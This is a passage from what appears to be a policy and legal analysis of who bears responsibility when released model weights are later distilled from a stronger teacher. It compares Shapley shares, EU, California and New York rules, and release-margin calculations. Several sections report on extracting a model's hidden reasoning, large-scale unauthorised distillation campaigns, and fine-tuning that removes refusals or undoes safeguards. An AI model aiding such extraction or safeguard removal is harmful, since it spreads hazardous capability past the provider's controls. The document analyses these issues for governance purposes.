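No available action removes exactly the 6 points attributed to the release. Withholding the release removes 7 points, and withholding the teacher removes 17. Either is enough to stay below the threshold and prevent a disaster, so the choice in practice depends on who can act most easily and reliably, which may be the party with the smaller share.

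Dividing liability into shares can discourage prevention. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 and the releaser could have prevented it for 40, but it expects to pay only its 27% share. Paying 27 is cheaper than spending 40, so a releaser that considers only its own costs lets the disaster happen. *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (van Velthoven and van Wijck) reports that rules charging each party a fraction of the harm tend to be inefficient when the parties cause it jointly.

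Lando and Schweizer reach a more favourable result, finding that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give the best possible incentives when the parties act at the same time. They compare these with the but-for test, under which two developers can both stay careless. Suppose a careless release by either developer is enough to cause a disaster costing 100, and taking care costs each developer 10. Under the but-for test, if each expects the other to be careless, neither spends the 10, because the disaster would happen anyway and neither would be liable. If each expects the other to be careful, both take care, because a careless developer would be liable for the full 100. Either pattern can persist. With Shapley shares, two careless developers pay 50 each, so each has a reason to spend the 10 whatever it expects of the other.

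The disagreement comes largely from whether a careful party has to pay. Lando and Schweizer study a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care pays nothing. A releaser that should have spent 40 on care and didn't could then owe the whole 100 if everyone else had been careful. Fixed percentages don't have this effect, because each party owes its share regardless of care.

Their result also assumes that the parties act simultaneously, whereas a releaser publishes long before a later provider decides how to protect its model. The releaser can therefore take less care itself and rely on the provider to be careful later. Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the bill among wrongdoers after one of them has compensated the victim, not as a deterrent.

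### What a teacher provider can still do

The provider of a closed teacher can still act after the releaser has lost control of the weights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the modifier obtains. Limiting those outputs can therefore reduce the gain directly. The provider can withhold the reasoning traces, refuse suspicious requests, close accounts and warn other companies.

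Defences against extracting a model's hidden reasoning can change quickly. In one internal OpenAI test, automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind a model's answer to an earlier prompt. OpenAI reports that they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. In a second test, which targeted reasoning about the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. According to OKDIARIO, the attacks came from six models and adapted to the system's responses. OpenAI said it was also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

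The company ran these tests itself, and both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the safeguards may not account for the whole fall. Even with a low success rate, someone who tries often enough can extract a lot of material. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users during two days of the campaign it disrupted in July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. If the test's rates had applied to those requests, about 8,600 would have succeeded against the original safeguards and 32 against the new ones. The new safeguards can't recover anything that people extracted earlier. The campaign began on 1 July, and OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July.

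The tests also cover only the hidden reasoning. A modifier can still train on the output that ordinary customers see, and in OpenAI's own study this sometimes produced a better student than training on the exact reasoning. The improvement from 54.0% to 0.2% therefore doesn't mean that the teacher's contribution to a student's hazard score has fallen by a similar proportion.

A company that publishes its teacher's weights has none of these options. It is itself a releaser and has to judge before publication what its model might teach others. The direct danger from its own weights may be the larger concern, since anyone who removed the safeguards from the teacher in the example would have a model that scores 80.

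### Whether to charge the provider when access was unauthorised

Permission from the teacher's provider makes no difference to causation. If a modifier obtained the teacher's outputs through false accounts, those outputs were just as necessary to the score of 65 as if the provider had sold them for that purpose. The provider is still a but-for cause and a NESS cause, so any excuse must rest on its conduct.

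One argument for holding the provider responsible is that it built the capability, earns money from access to it and holds the usage records. Two years after the release, only the provider and the modifier in the example can still reduce the gain. A provider that acts against extraction every week can also hardly be surprised by it. OpenAI said it had detected several unauthorised distillation campaigns during 2026 and had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, Asianet Newsable reports. Providers would have less reason to pay for such defences if they were never held responsible for what people extracted.

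The provider replies that it is also a victim of the modifier, since it forbade the use, tried to prevent it and gained nothing from the result. No defence stops every attempt, so holding the provider responsible for every successful one would punish even providers that took excellent precautions. Providers would probably respond by restricting access for everyone, including researchers and people defending computer systems. A provider might also stop publishing what it learns about extraction campaigns if each disclosure became evidence against it. OpenAI confirmed some of the weaknesses that outside researchers had reported to it, and penalising such candour would make future weaknesses harder to fix.

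It can be unclear how far access was unauthorised. Most providers' terms forbid using their models to build competing ones, but Lambert writes in Interconnects that providers have mostly not enforced this term. Until the recent action against Chinese companies, he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a corporate customer. He thinks the wrong in the disputed cases is breaking into what a provider has hidden, and that ordinary distillation should not carry the same stigma. On that view, a provider that tolerated training on its visible answers for years has a weak claim to have been wronged by it, but a much stronger claim if someone used deception to obtain hidden reasoning.

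Judging the provider by its carelessness, as courts do in the cricket example, answers most of the objections. We then compare what happened with what would have happened if the provider had put reasonable defences around the same teacher. If those defences would have kept the modified weights at 57, below the threshold, the provider's neglect was a cause of crossing it. If the modifier would have reached 62 anyway, the neglect was not a cause, and the provider has a good case even though its teacher was indispensable. Outsiders can apply this standard only if they know what good defences can achieve, which is a reason to support Lambert's request that American companies say more about why their interfaces are hard to secure.

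The reasoning a releaser uses to shift responsibility to the provider also applies to the releaser's own conduct. If a breach of the provider's terms excuses the provider, a breach of the releaser's licence should excuse the releaser. If the provider has to answer for foreseeable theft, it seems the releaser should also answer for foreseeable misuse of weights it gave away.

### Modifiers and chains of re-release

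The modifier chooses the weights, the teacher and the training data, and can stop at any point. The modifier can also test the finished model before anyone else has it, and so can know much more about it than the original releaser, who had to guess how strong a future teacher would be. Even a modifier who trains for a harmless purpose has reason to run a hazard test, because dangerous capability can be a by-product.

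If the modifier keeps the modified model private, the danger is limited to what the modifier and anyone who steals the model might do. Publishing it is another irreversible release, which needs its own margin. The modifier should usually set that margin afresh, because the modified weights start closer to the threshold and may respond differently to further training.

Such chains are common. Lambert writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and others can now train on Nemotron's outputs or continue training from its weights. Suppose three modifiers in turn train and republish the released weights from the example, and each step requires all the earlier ones. To keep the calculation short, assume that each modifier's figure includes its teacher and that there is no substitute.

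| Party | Score of the published model | Points added | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original releaser | 30 | – | 13.9 |
| First modifier | 48 | 18 | 13.9 |
| Second modifier | 56 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Third modifier | 65 | 9 | 2.3 |

Ferey and Dehez call problems of this form sequential liability games. The Shapley value divides each rise equally among everyone it depended on. The releaser and the first modifier split the first 18 points, three parties split the next 8, and all four split the last 9. The third modifier receives the smallest share, although its model is the only one above the threshold. Yet it could have prevented the crossing by not publishing, and it was the only party that could have measured a score of 65 beforehand. Its duty to test and withhold is therefore the most valuable in the chain for prevention.

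If a modifier trains a student on a closed model's outputs and publishes it, others can use that student as a teacher without going through the original provider. Better defences at the closed provider can then limit what people extract from its own service, but not what they learn from the published student.

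## Legal rules that assign responsibility for a modified model

Regulators need a simpler rule than the Shapley value for deciding which company in a model's development chain has legal duties. Lawmakers have tried measuring the computing power a modifier used, tracing a model's descent from a teacher, judging whether a model contributed materially to a harm, and deciding whether a change was large enough to make a new product. These rules can assign responsibility for the same model differently.

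Suppose a releaser trains a base model with 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and publishes the weights. A modifier then uses 10²² operations to distill into them a later teacher that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The distillation run uses 0.1% as many operations as the base model's training.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A developer that releases a model's weights is therefore normally the provider of that model. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the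 model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

In the case, a third of the original model's training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the modifier's run would have to be about 330 times larger to reach it. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For models below the systemic-risk level, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The run in the case is below this threshold too.

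The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It also expects a run above the threshold to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. That expectation assumes that a change becomes harder to foresee as the compute used to make it grows. A small distillation run with a surprisingly good teacher may be harder to predict than a large run on ordinary text.

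A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. A modifier below the threshold has none of these duties, and the guidelines do not make the releaser the provider of a version that someone else modified.

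The AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the base model in the case is exactly at that threshold. If the releaser's estimate is slightly higher, it must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, even if the licence is open source. If the estimate is lower and the licence qualifies as open source, the releaser is exempt from most of the documentation duties as well. Nobody in the case would then have to test the modified model for hazards under these provisions, unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the releaser's duties could depend on a difference smaller than the permitted error.

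Several modifiers in a row can also each stay below the threshold. If three modifiers each add 30% to the computing used to make the version they started from, the total more than doubles, but none of them becomes a provider.

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also promises to assess each case individually, so it could decide that a small distillation run had changed a model significantly. Its *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely, because it treats modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute to modify it.

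### The computing behind the teacher

For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computing a teacher uses to generate synthetic data (training text that a model wrote) toward the student's total, unless the data are public. A modifier who generates 100 samples and keeps ten has to count the computing for all 100. For other models, the Commission counts only computing that directly adjusts the weights, which excludes generating the text.

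Even the stricter count would not bring the modifier in the case near one third of the base's training compute. Suppose the base has 100 billion parameters and the teacher has a trillion. By the Commission's approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²² operations are enough to train the student on about 17 billion tokens. If the teacher uses two operations per parameter to generate a token, generating that text takes 3.3 × 10²² operations, over three times as many as training on it. If the modifier kept only a tenth of what the teacher generated, the total for generation and training would rise to about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, or 3.4% of the base's training compute.

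The Commission leaves out the computing used to generate public synthetic data, because a modifier may be unable to tell such data from other public text. It also leaves out the computing used to train the "parent" model in a distillation. In the case, the teacher's training took more than ten times as many operations as the base's. Including it would absurdly put anyone who fine-tuned the base on a hundred of the teacher's answers above the one-third threshold. But leaving it out means a modifier gets the same result under the rule whether the teacher is mediocre or excellent.

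### SB 1047 and derivatives that stayed with the original developer

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned less heavily remained a derivative of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and such derivatives from causing critical harm.

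For a base model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's threshold for modifications was about 30% of the original training compute, close to the Commission's one third. For one trained with 10²⁷, it was 3%. The two rules differ more on modifications below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines leave a lightly modified version without a provider of its own, whereas SB 1047 would have kept whoever released the base model responsible for it.

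SB 1047 would not have covered the base model in this case because it is too small. If the releaser had trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million, the releaser would have remained responsible for the distilled version, however strong the teacher was. Although a releaser can't supervise people who have downloaded its weights, it can test before release what they might achieve, and it can decide not to publish. The bill would also have required reasonable care, so a releaser that took proper precautions would not have breached its duty merely because a modifier later caused harm.

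### The distillation clause that New York removed

The main definition of a frontier model in New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). A second clause covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost was more than $5 million, a figure given by the law firm Willkie (2025). A student model could therefore count as a frontier model because of its teacher, even if its own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

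The teacher in the case would have qualified if it cost enough to train, but the distillation run cost far too little to meet the second clause. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an H100 processor can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second but runs at half that rate. On those figures, the run would take about 5,600 processor-hours and cost $14,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. At the same price, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so for a base of this size, New York's clause would have started to apply at about the same amount of computing as the EU rule.

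If the $5 million threshold includes the cost of training the base, which would be about $14 million at the same price, the student would count as a frontier model. The modifier would still probably have had no duties, because they fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A leading AI company that distilled a rival's model could meet that condition, but a small team could not.

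The clause addressed cheap models that become dangerous by learning from a teacher, which a rule based only on the student's computing power would not cover. But descent from a teacher is a poor measure of danger. The clause would have covered a student that learned only customer service from a frontier model, if it cost enough, but not one that learned weapons chemistry from a teacher just below 10²⁶ operations. Enforcement would also have required proving which model was the teacher, which is hard to do from finished weights.

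Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models without being specific enough. That objection was to the bill as a whole and doesn't explain why the distillation clause was removed. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

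### How later training counts in New York, California and Congress

The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley describes the definition as nearly word for word the same as the one in California's SB 53, a transparency law in effect since January 2026.

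A developer can therefore cross the threshold after pre-training. If it trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, although neither run would be enough alone. In the case, the base and the distillation run add up to 1.001 × 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. The New York definitions contain no rule for adding the operations used to train a teacher or those the teacher used to generate the data.

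The act is less clear about what happens when one company modifies another's frontier model. Suppose a company uses 10²² operations to modify open weights that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The finished model is above the threshold, but the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, and the modifier used only a tiny part of it. Read literally, the definition leaves out the modifier and would apply mainly to companies that keep training their own models. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

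The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later training together with the original run. Its definitions have no separate category for derivatives or distilled models. The Commerce Department official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which would make it hard to bring models distilled with little compute under the law later.

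The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that has offered a frontier model only through its own service might therefore have to reassess the model before publishing its weights, when the developer can still set a margin. But the bill would not apply to the base model in the case, which is too small.

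### The material-contribution exclusion

Under the amended RAISE Act, frontier developers assess "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that their work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". The FRONTIER Act has almost the same exclusion.

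This is the closest any of these laws comes to the causal questions about weights and teachers. The act's definitions do not specify what makes a contribution material. In the invented example, a releaser could call the 7 points its release adds over the substitute immaterial, while a critic could answer that those points took the model past the threshold. The release's Shapley share is also much larger for crossing the threshold than for the points, and the act provides no way to choose between the two shares.

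It is also unclear whether distillation counts as combining the model with "other software". Calling the model from an agent program plainly does, but a teacher whose outputs have changed the model's weights may be on another company's servers, or no longer exist, by the time the student causes harm. If distillation doesn't count, the exclusion doesn't help the releaser, although the main definition still applies only if the releaser's work contributes materially to the harm.

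New York's definition of "deploy" expressly includes making a frontier model available to others for modification. A releaser of frontier weights would therefore struggle to argue that its risk assessment need only cover the model as released.

The act also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A releaser can therefore cite a textbook as a substitute source, but not a competitor's weights. New York has in effect chosen a pre-AI baseline for information, which prevents releasers from using each release to excuse the next.

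In the case, the base isn't a frontier model, so its releaser doesn't have to make an assessment. The teacher's provider does, but the assessment mainly covers what the teacher itself might do. The definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident "involving a frontier model" that gives expert-level weapons help, carries out certain serious acts such as a cyberattack without human oversight, or evades control. The student is too small to be a frontier model, so if the student gives the weapons help, the incident may fall outside the provider's assessment even though the provider's model taught the student.

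These definitions determine who must assess and report risks, not who compensates victims. Cooley notes that the amendment removed an earlier ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private individuals cannot sue under the act.

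### Substantial modification under EU product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to compensate people for death, injury, and some damage to property and data caused by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It doesn't mention model weights, so a court would have to decide whether weights published without a finished application are software or information, which the directive excludes.

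Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product, regardless of how much computing power the modification used. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the risk. A distillation run of 10²² operations that raised a model's score from 48 to 65 would clearly increase the risk. The Commission's one-third rule doesn't apply, because its guidelines concern only the AI Act.

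The foresight condition could discourage releasers from planning ahead. If a releaser records before publication that later teachers will probably raise its model's hazard score, it has foreseen the change, so the modification may not count as substantial and the modifier may not become the manufacturer. A releaser that recorded nothing could more easily pass responsibility to the modifier. Courts could avoid this result by asking what a competent risk assessment would have foreseen, but the directive's definition refers to the assessment the manufacturer made.

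It is also unclear whether the releaser of open weights controls later modifications. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a modification if it "authorises or consents to" it. Open licences generally permit anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading the releaser has authorised every modification in advance. In the similar case of someone connecting another component, under the directive's preamble a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making this technically possible or by failing to forbid it. But a licence goes further by granting permission. If that permission counts as authorisation, the releaser could remain liable for defects that modifiers introduced years later. Otherwise, the releaser can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it published the weights.

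Released weights can also be a component of somebody else's product. If a company builds defective weights into a medical assistant that injures a patient, the directive lets the patient seek full compensation from either the company or the weights' manufacturer, without having to divide the harm between them. The teacher is much less likely to be a component, because the student learned from the teacher's outputs but doesn't contain the teacher or connect to it. A claimant could describe the outputs as an intangible raw material, but the exclusion for information makes that argument difficult.

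The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist or researcher who posts a modified model for free would normally be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model. A business that gives away weights to attract customers isn't exempt merely because the weights are free, since a free product can still be supplied as part of a commercial activity. Some open-weight releases may also fail to qualify as open source, because the preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and most open-weight releases omit the training code.

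The exemption leaves a gap in the disaster scenario that releasers most need to plan for. An anonymous modifier could distil a teacher into the base model and post the result for free, and someone could then use it in an attack. The modifier would probably be exempt, and the releaser could argue that its original weights were not defective. Victims might still sue under other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

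The directive would help claimants prove their case in the situations it covers. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant records, which might include the training data and earlier versions of the model needed for a comparison with a model trained without the teacher. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that the defect probably caused the damage.

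Product Law Perspective (2026) points out that a later substantial modification can bring a product released before December 2026 under the new directive. If someone substantially modified weights published in 2025 for sale in 2027, the result would count as a new product and the modifier as its manufacturer.

### The case under each rule

| Rule | What determines responsibility | Result in the case |
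|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | Modifier's computing as a share of the original | 0.1%, so the modifier is not a provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Size of the base, then size of the modification | Base too small; if large enough, the releaser keeps the derivative |
| Original RAISE Act | Descent from a frontier teacher, with cost thresholds | Run too cheap, unless the base's cost counts; small modifiers have no duties either way |
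| Amended RAISE Act and SB 53 | Total training of the model above 10²⁶ | 1.001 × 10²⁵, so the student is not a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Total training of the model above 10²⁶ | Same |
| Product Liability Directive | New or greater hazard, control and commercial supply | Modifier liable for defects if it supplies the model commercially; releaser's position unsettled |

Only the directive can make a modifier responsible when the modification did not take a large amount of computing or money, and only after someone has suffered harm.

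### Why 0.1% of the computing can add much more capability

Computing power predicts capability fairly well when developers use similar data and methods. In ordinary training, a model's loss falls roughly as a small power of the computing $C$. If the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, an illustrative value, then 0.1% more computing multiplies it by

$$1.001^{-0.05} \approx 0.99995$$

which is an improvement of 0.005%. On that basis a regulator could reasonably ignore the modifier's run. But the run in the case isn't a little more of the same training. It uses text from a teacher that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the modifier gets the benefit of that work without repeating it. If this were the run in the invented example, 0.1% of the computing would add 17 points, nearly half of the 35-point post-release gain, and take the model over the hazard threshold.

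O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment shows that fine-tuning with similar shares of the pre-training compute can have very different effects. Fine-tuning with at most about 0.05% of that compute quickly undid circuit breaking, but models trained without the hazardous documents still resisted fine-tuning on that scale. The difference came from the weights and the training text, which a compute share does not measure.

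A modification can also use a lot of compute without making the model more dangerous. A modifier who spent 4 × 10²⁴ operations training the base model on legal documents in several languages would exceed the Commission's one-third threshold and become a provider, although the model's hazard score might not change.

Adding the teacher's training to the calculation doesn't solve the problem. The teacher would then account for at least 91% of the operations behind the student, the base for about 9% and the distillation run for less than 0.01%. Those figures would be the same if the modifier had trained the student on a thousand of the teacher's answers about gardening. The teacher's share is therefore either almost zero or at least 91%, depending on whether its training is counted, and neither figure comes from a test of what the student can do.

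The European Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability. It prefers the measure because developers can estimate it easily, even before training, and small companies can check whether a rule applies to them without running expensive tests. These advantages matter for a rule that thousands of modifiers must follow. But the Commission wants to know whether a modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and a hazard test before and after the modification would measure such a change much more directly.

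## How large a margin each rule requires

A hazard test before and after a modification measures how much it changed a model, but a releaser has to decide before anyone has made the modification. It can only estimate how far the score might rise, and publish if the weights would still be below the hazard threshold. Let $H$ be the threshold, $s$ the model's score as shipped, and $g$ the growth the releaser has to allow for. The margin is $H - s$, and the releaser may publish if

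$$H - s > g$$

In the invented example, the threshold is 60 and the model scores 30 at release, so the margin is 30 points. The rules for attributing later growth lead to different decisions because they count different things in $g$.

A releaser that has to allow for all later growth needs 35 points, since the weights end at 65. It is 5 points short and can't publish. If it has to allow only for what a modifier could do on release day, it needs 10 points and has 20 to spare. If later public data and methods count but stronger teachers don't, it needs 18 and has 12 to spare. Counting the teachers it could have foreseen puts the requirement between 18 and 35, and the release fails if a foreseeable teacher would add 12 points or more. (The margin has to be slightly above each of these figures, because a score of exactly 60 is already unacceptable.)

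The releaser has to measure the margin and the growth from the same starting score. A modifier can raise the score from 30 to 40 on release day, partly by removing refusals. The margin from 40 is 20 points and the later growth is 25, so the release still fails by 5 points. But a releaser would wrongly publish if it compared the shipped model's 30-point margin with the 25 points of growth after release day.

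Training the model to refuse more often doesn't help either. If extra refusals cut the shipped score to 20, the margin rises to 40. But modifiers can remove the refusals, so the growth rises to 45.

The substitute rule permits a release if $R - S \le d$, where $R$ is the released weights' score, $S$ is the substitute's, and $d$ is the largest increment allowed. If $d$ is 5, the release passes on release day, when it adds 4 points, and fails two years later, when it adds 7. The rule sets no distance from the threshold, so with the same $d$ it would permit weights that reached 95 if the substitute reached 92, and forbid weights that reached 20 if the substitute reached 12.

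The rule in the last row of the table counts only the releaser's Shapley share. It adds the release's 6 points to 43, the score that open weights reach without the release or the later teacher.

| Rule | Scores compared | Margin needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later growth | 65 with 60 | 35 | Withhold |
| Release-day resources only | 40 with 60 | 10 | Publish |
| Later data and methods, no stronger teacher | 48 with 60 | 18 | Publish |
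| Later data and methods, plus foreseeable teachers | 48 to 65 with 60 | 18 to 35 | Publish only if those teachers add less than 12 |
| Substitute, on release day | 40 with 36 | None set | Publish if the limit is 5 |
| Substitute, two years later with the teacher | 65 with 58 | None set | Withhold if the limit is 5 |
| Releaser's Shapley share | 49 with 60 | 19 | Publish |

Whichever rule the releaser follows, if it publishes, modifiers can bring the weights to 65.

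### The gap left by apportionment

Suppose a regulator tells each party to count only its own Shapley share. The releaser adds its 6 points to 43, gets 49 and publishes. The teacher provider adds its 16 points to 43, gets 59 and offers its model to customers. Both have complied, but each has left out the other's share, and the public faces a model that scores 65.

More contributors make the gap wider. If $b$ is the score without any of them and $n$ contributors have equal shares, each passes as long as its own share is below $H - b$. The combined score can then be anything up to

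$$b + n(H - b)$$

When $b$ is 43, the limit is 77 for two contributors, 94 for three and 111 for four. The limit for four is above the top of the scale, so four contributors could all comply and still produce a model with the highest possible score.

A regulator could avoid this by dividing up the available room instead of the growth. Open weights can rise by 17 points, from 43 to 60. Dividing those points in proportion to the Shapley shares gives the releaser about 4.6 and the provider about 12.4. The releaser would exceed its allowance by 1.4 points and the provider by 3.6, so both would have to reduce their contributions. This resembles a cap on pollution, where permits add up to the total that the regulator will accept. But somebody has to know both contributions before the release, when the teacher in the example doesn't exist yet.

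After the release, only the teacher provider can reduce the gain. It could keep the released weights below 60 by cutting its contribution from 17 points to less than 12, a reduction of about 30%. It also knows more than the releaser did, because it can train already released weights on its own model's outputs and measure what happens. This is a strong reason to require the provider to run such tests before it offers a new model, and to restrict access if the results are bad.

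It is a weaker reason for the releaser to leave the remaining growth to the provider. The releaser doesn't know who the provider will be, or whether any law will bind it. Several companies may offer suitable teachers, and one careless provider is enough to allow that growth. If there are five providers, and each independently has a 90% chance of protecting its model well enough, the chance that all five succeed is 59%.

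The releaser's margin should therefore cover the whole gain unless effective protection is already in place when it publishes. The provider should have its duty as well, even though the two duties overlap. The overlap will sometimes block a release that would have been safe, but dividing the duty leaves 16 of the 65 points out of the releaser's calculation, with no guarantee that anyone else will deal with them.

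Defenders can also cover some of the remainder by raising the threshold. If better software repair raised it to 66, a score of 65 would be tolerable and the example would pass. In an August 2026 essay, also titled *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert argues that no single company can handle the spread of cyber capability, and calls for governments or industry coalitions to prepare software across the economy. But a releaser should count only defences that people have built or are nearly certain to build, or it will again rely on somebody else's future effort.

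### When the later teacher is uncertain

The calculations so far treat the later teacher as certain. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that a strong teacher becomes accessible within two years. Growth is then 35 points with a probability of 20% and 18 points with a probability of 80%. If the releaser will accept at most a probability $a$ of crossing the threshold, it needs the smallest margin $m$ for which

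$$P(g > m) \le a$$

A releaser that tolerates a 10% chance of crossing the threshold needs a margin of 35 points, because any smaller margin would leave at least a 20% chance. One that tolerates a 25% chance needs only 18 points. The model in the example has a 30-point margin, so it fails at the 10% tolerance but passes at 25%. A margin equal to the average growth of 21.4 points would still leave a 20% chance of crossing.

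The tolerance should depend on what is at stake. If the release brings benefits worth $B$ and crossing the threshold would cause a loss of $L$, the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss when the probability of crossing is below $B/L$. A loss ten times as large as the benefit gives a tolerance of 10%, and one four times as large gives 25%. Under this rule, a rare disaster counts only as much as its expected loss, which many people would find too permissive.

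#### The length of the period

The chance of a strong teacher rises with the length of the period. If it is 20% over two years and the monthly chance is constant, then over $t$ years it is

$$1 - 0.8^{t/2}$$

The gain from public data and methods also grows over time. The next table assumes that this gain is 10 points on release day and rises by 4 points a year, and that a strong teacher would add 17 points whenever it became available.

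| Period | Chance of a strong teacher | Margin needed, 10% tolerance | Margin needed, 25% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 12 | 12 |
| 1 year | 11% | 31 | 14 |
| 2 years | 20% | 35 | 18 |
| 4 years | 36% | 43 | 43 |

A releaser with a 30-point margin and a 10% tolerance would fail over twelve months but pass over eleven, because the chance of a strong teacher is just below 10% over the shorter period. A releaser that can choose the period after seeing its test results can often get the decision it wants. In the standard risk-management process that Ziosi and colleagues follow, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse any particular risk. The releaser should also fix the period, the tolerance and the rule for counting growth then.

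No period is long enough to cover every possible use of published weights. Under the table's assumptions, the weights reach 60 after five years even if no stronger teacher ever appears. The period could reasonably end when the releaser expects defences to have made a score of 60 tolerable. It could also end when modifiers would have little reason to use such old weights, although that choice can excuse a release merely because others will publish something worse.

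The 20% figure is invented, and for cyberattacks it may be much too low. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, the gap AISI estimated, anyone will probably be able to download a teacher as strong as today's best closed model well within two years. A releaser that put the chance at 90% would need a margin of 35 points at either tolerance. A figure as low as 20% makes sense only for a teacher far stronger than any that exists when the releaser decides.

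#### Errors in the test and the forecast

The estimate of the final score is also uncertain. Suppose the test and the growth forecast together have a standard error of 4 points, with errors equally likely in either direction. At the 25% tolerance, the required margin over two years rises from 18 points to about 24, because the 20% chance that the teacher arrives leaves only 5 percentage points of tolerated risk for the case where no teacher appears and the estimate is too low. At the 10% tolerance, the required margin stays at 35 points, because the weights then cross the threshold only if the teacher arrives and the estimate is also too low, which has a 10% chance (half of 20%). A releaser that tolerated only a 5% risk would need a margin of about 38 points.

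A test of the worst that modifiers could do with a model is more likely to underestimate its capability than to overestimate it. Casper and colleagues point out that small amounts of fine-tuning and repeated reasoning have brought models well above their advertised performance, and that researchers don't understand these "capability overhangs" well in open models. If the developer's attempt at malicious fine-tuning reached 40 when a better team could have reached 45, the releaser needs 5 more points of margin, and repeating the same test would not reveal the error.

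Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that even extensive tests could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold. If a developer can't establish how capable its model is now, a margin calculated to the nearest point is far more precise than the evidence supports.

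### What the EU code and published frameworks require

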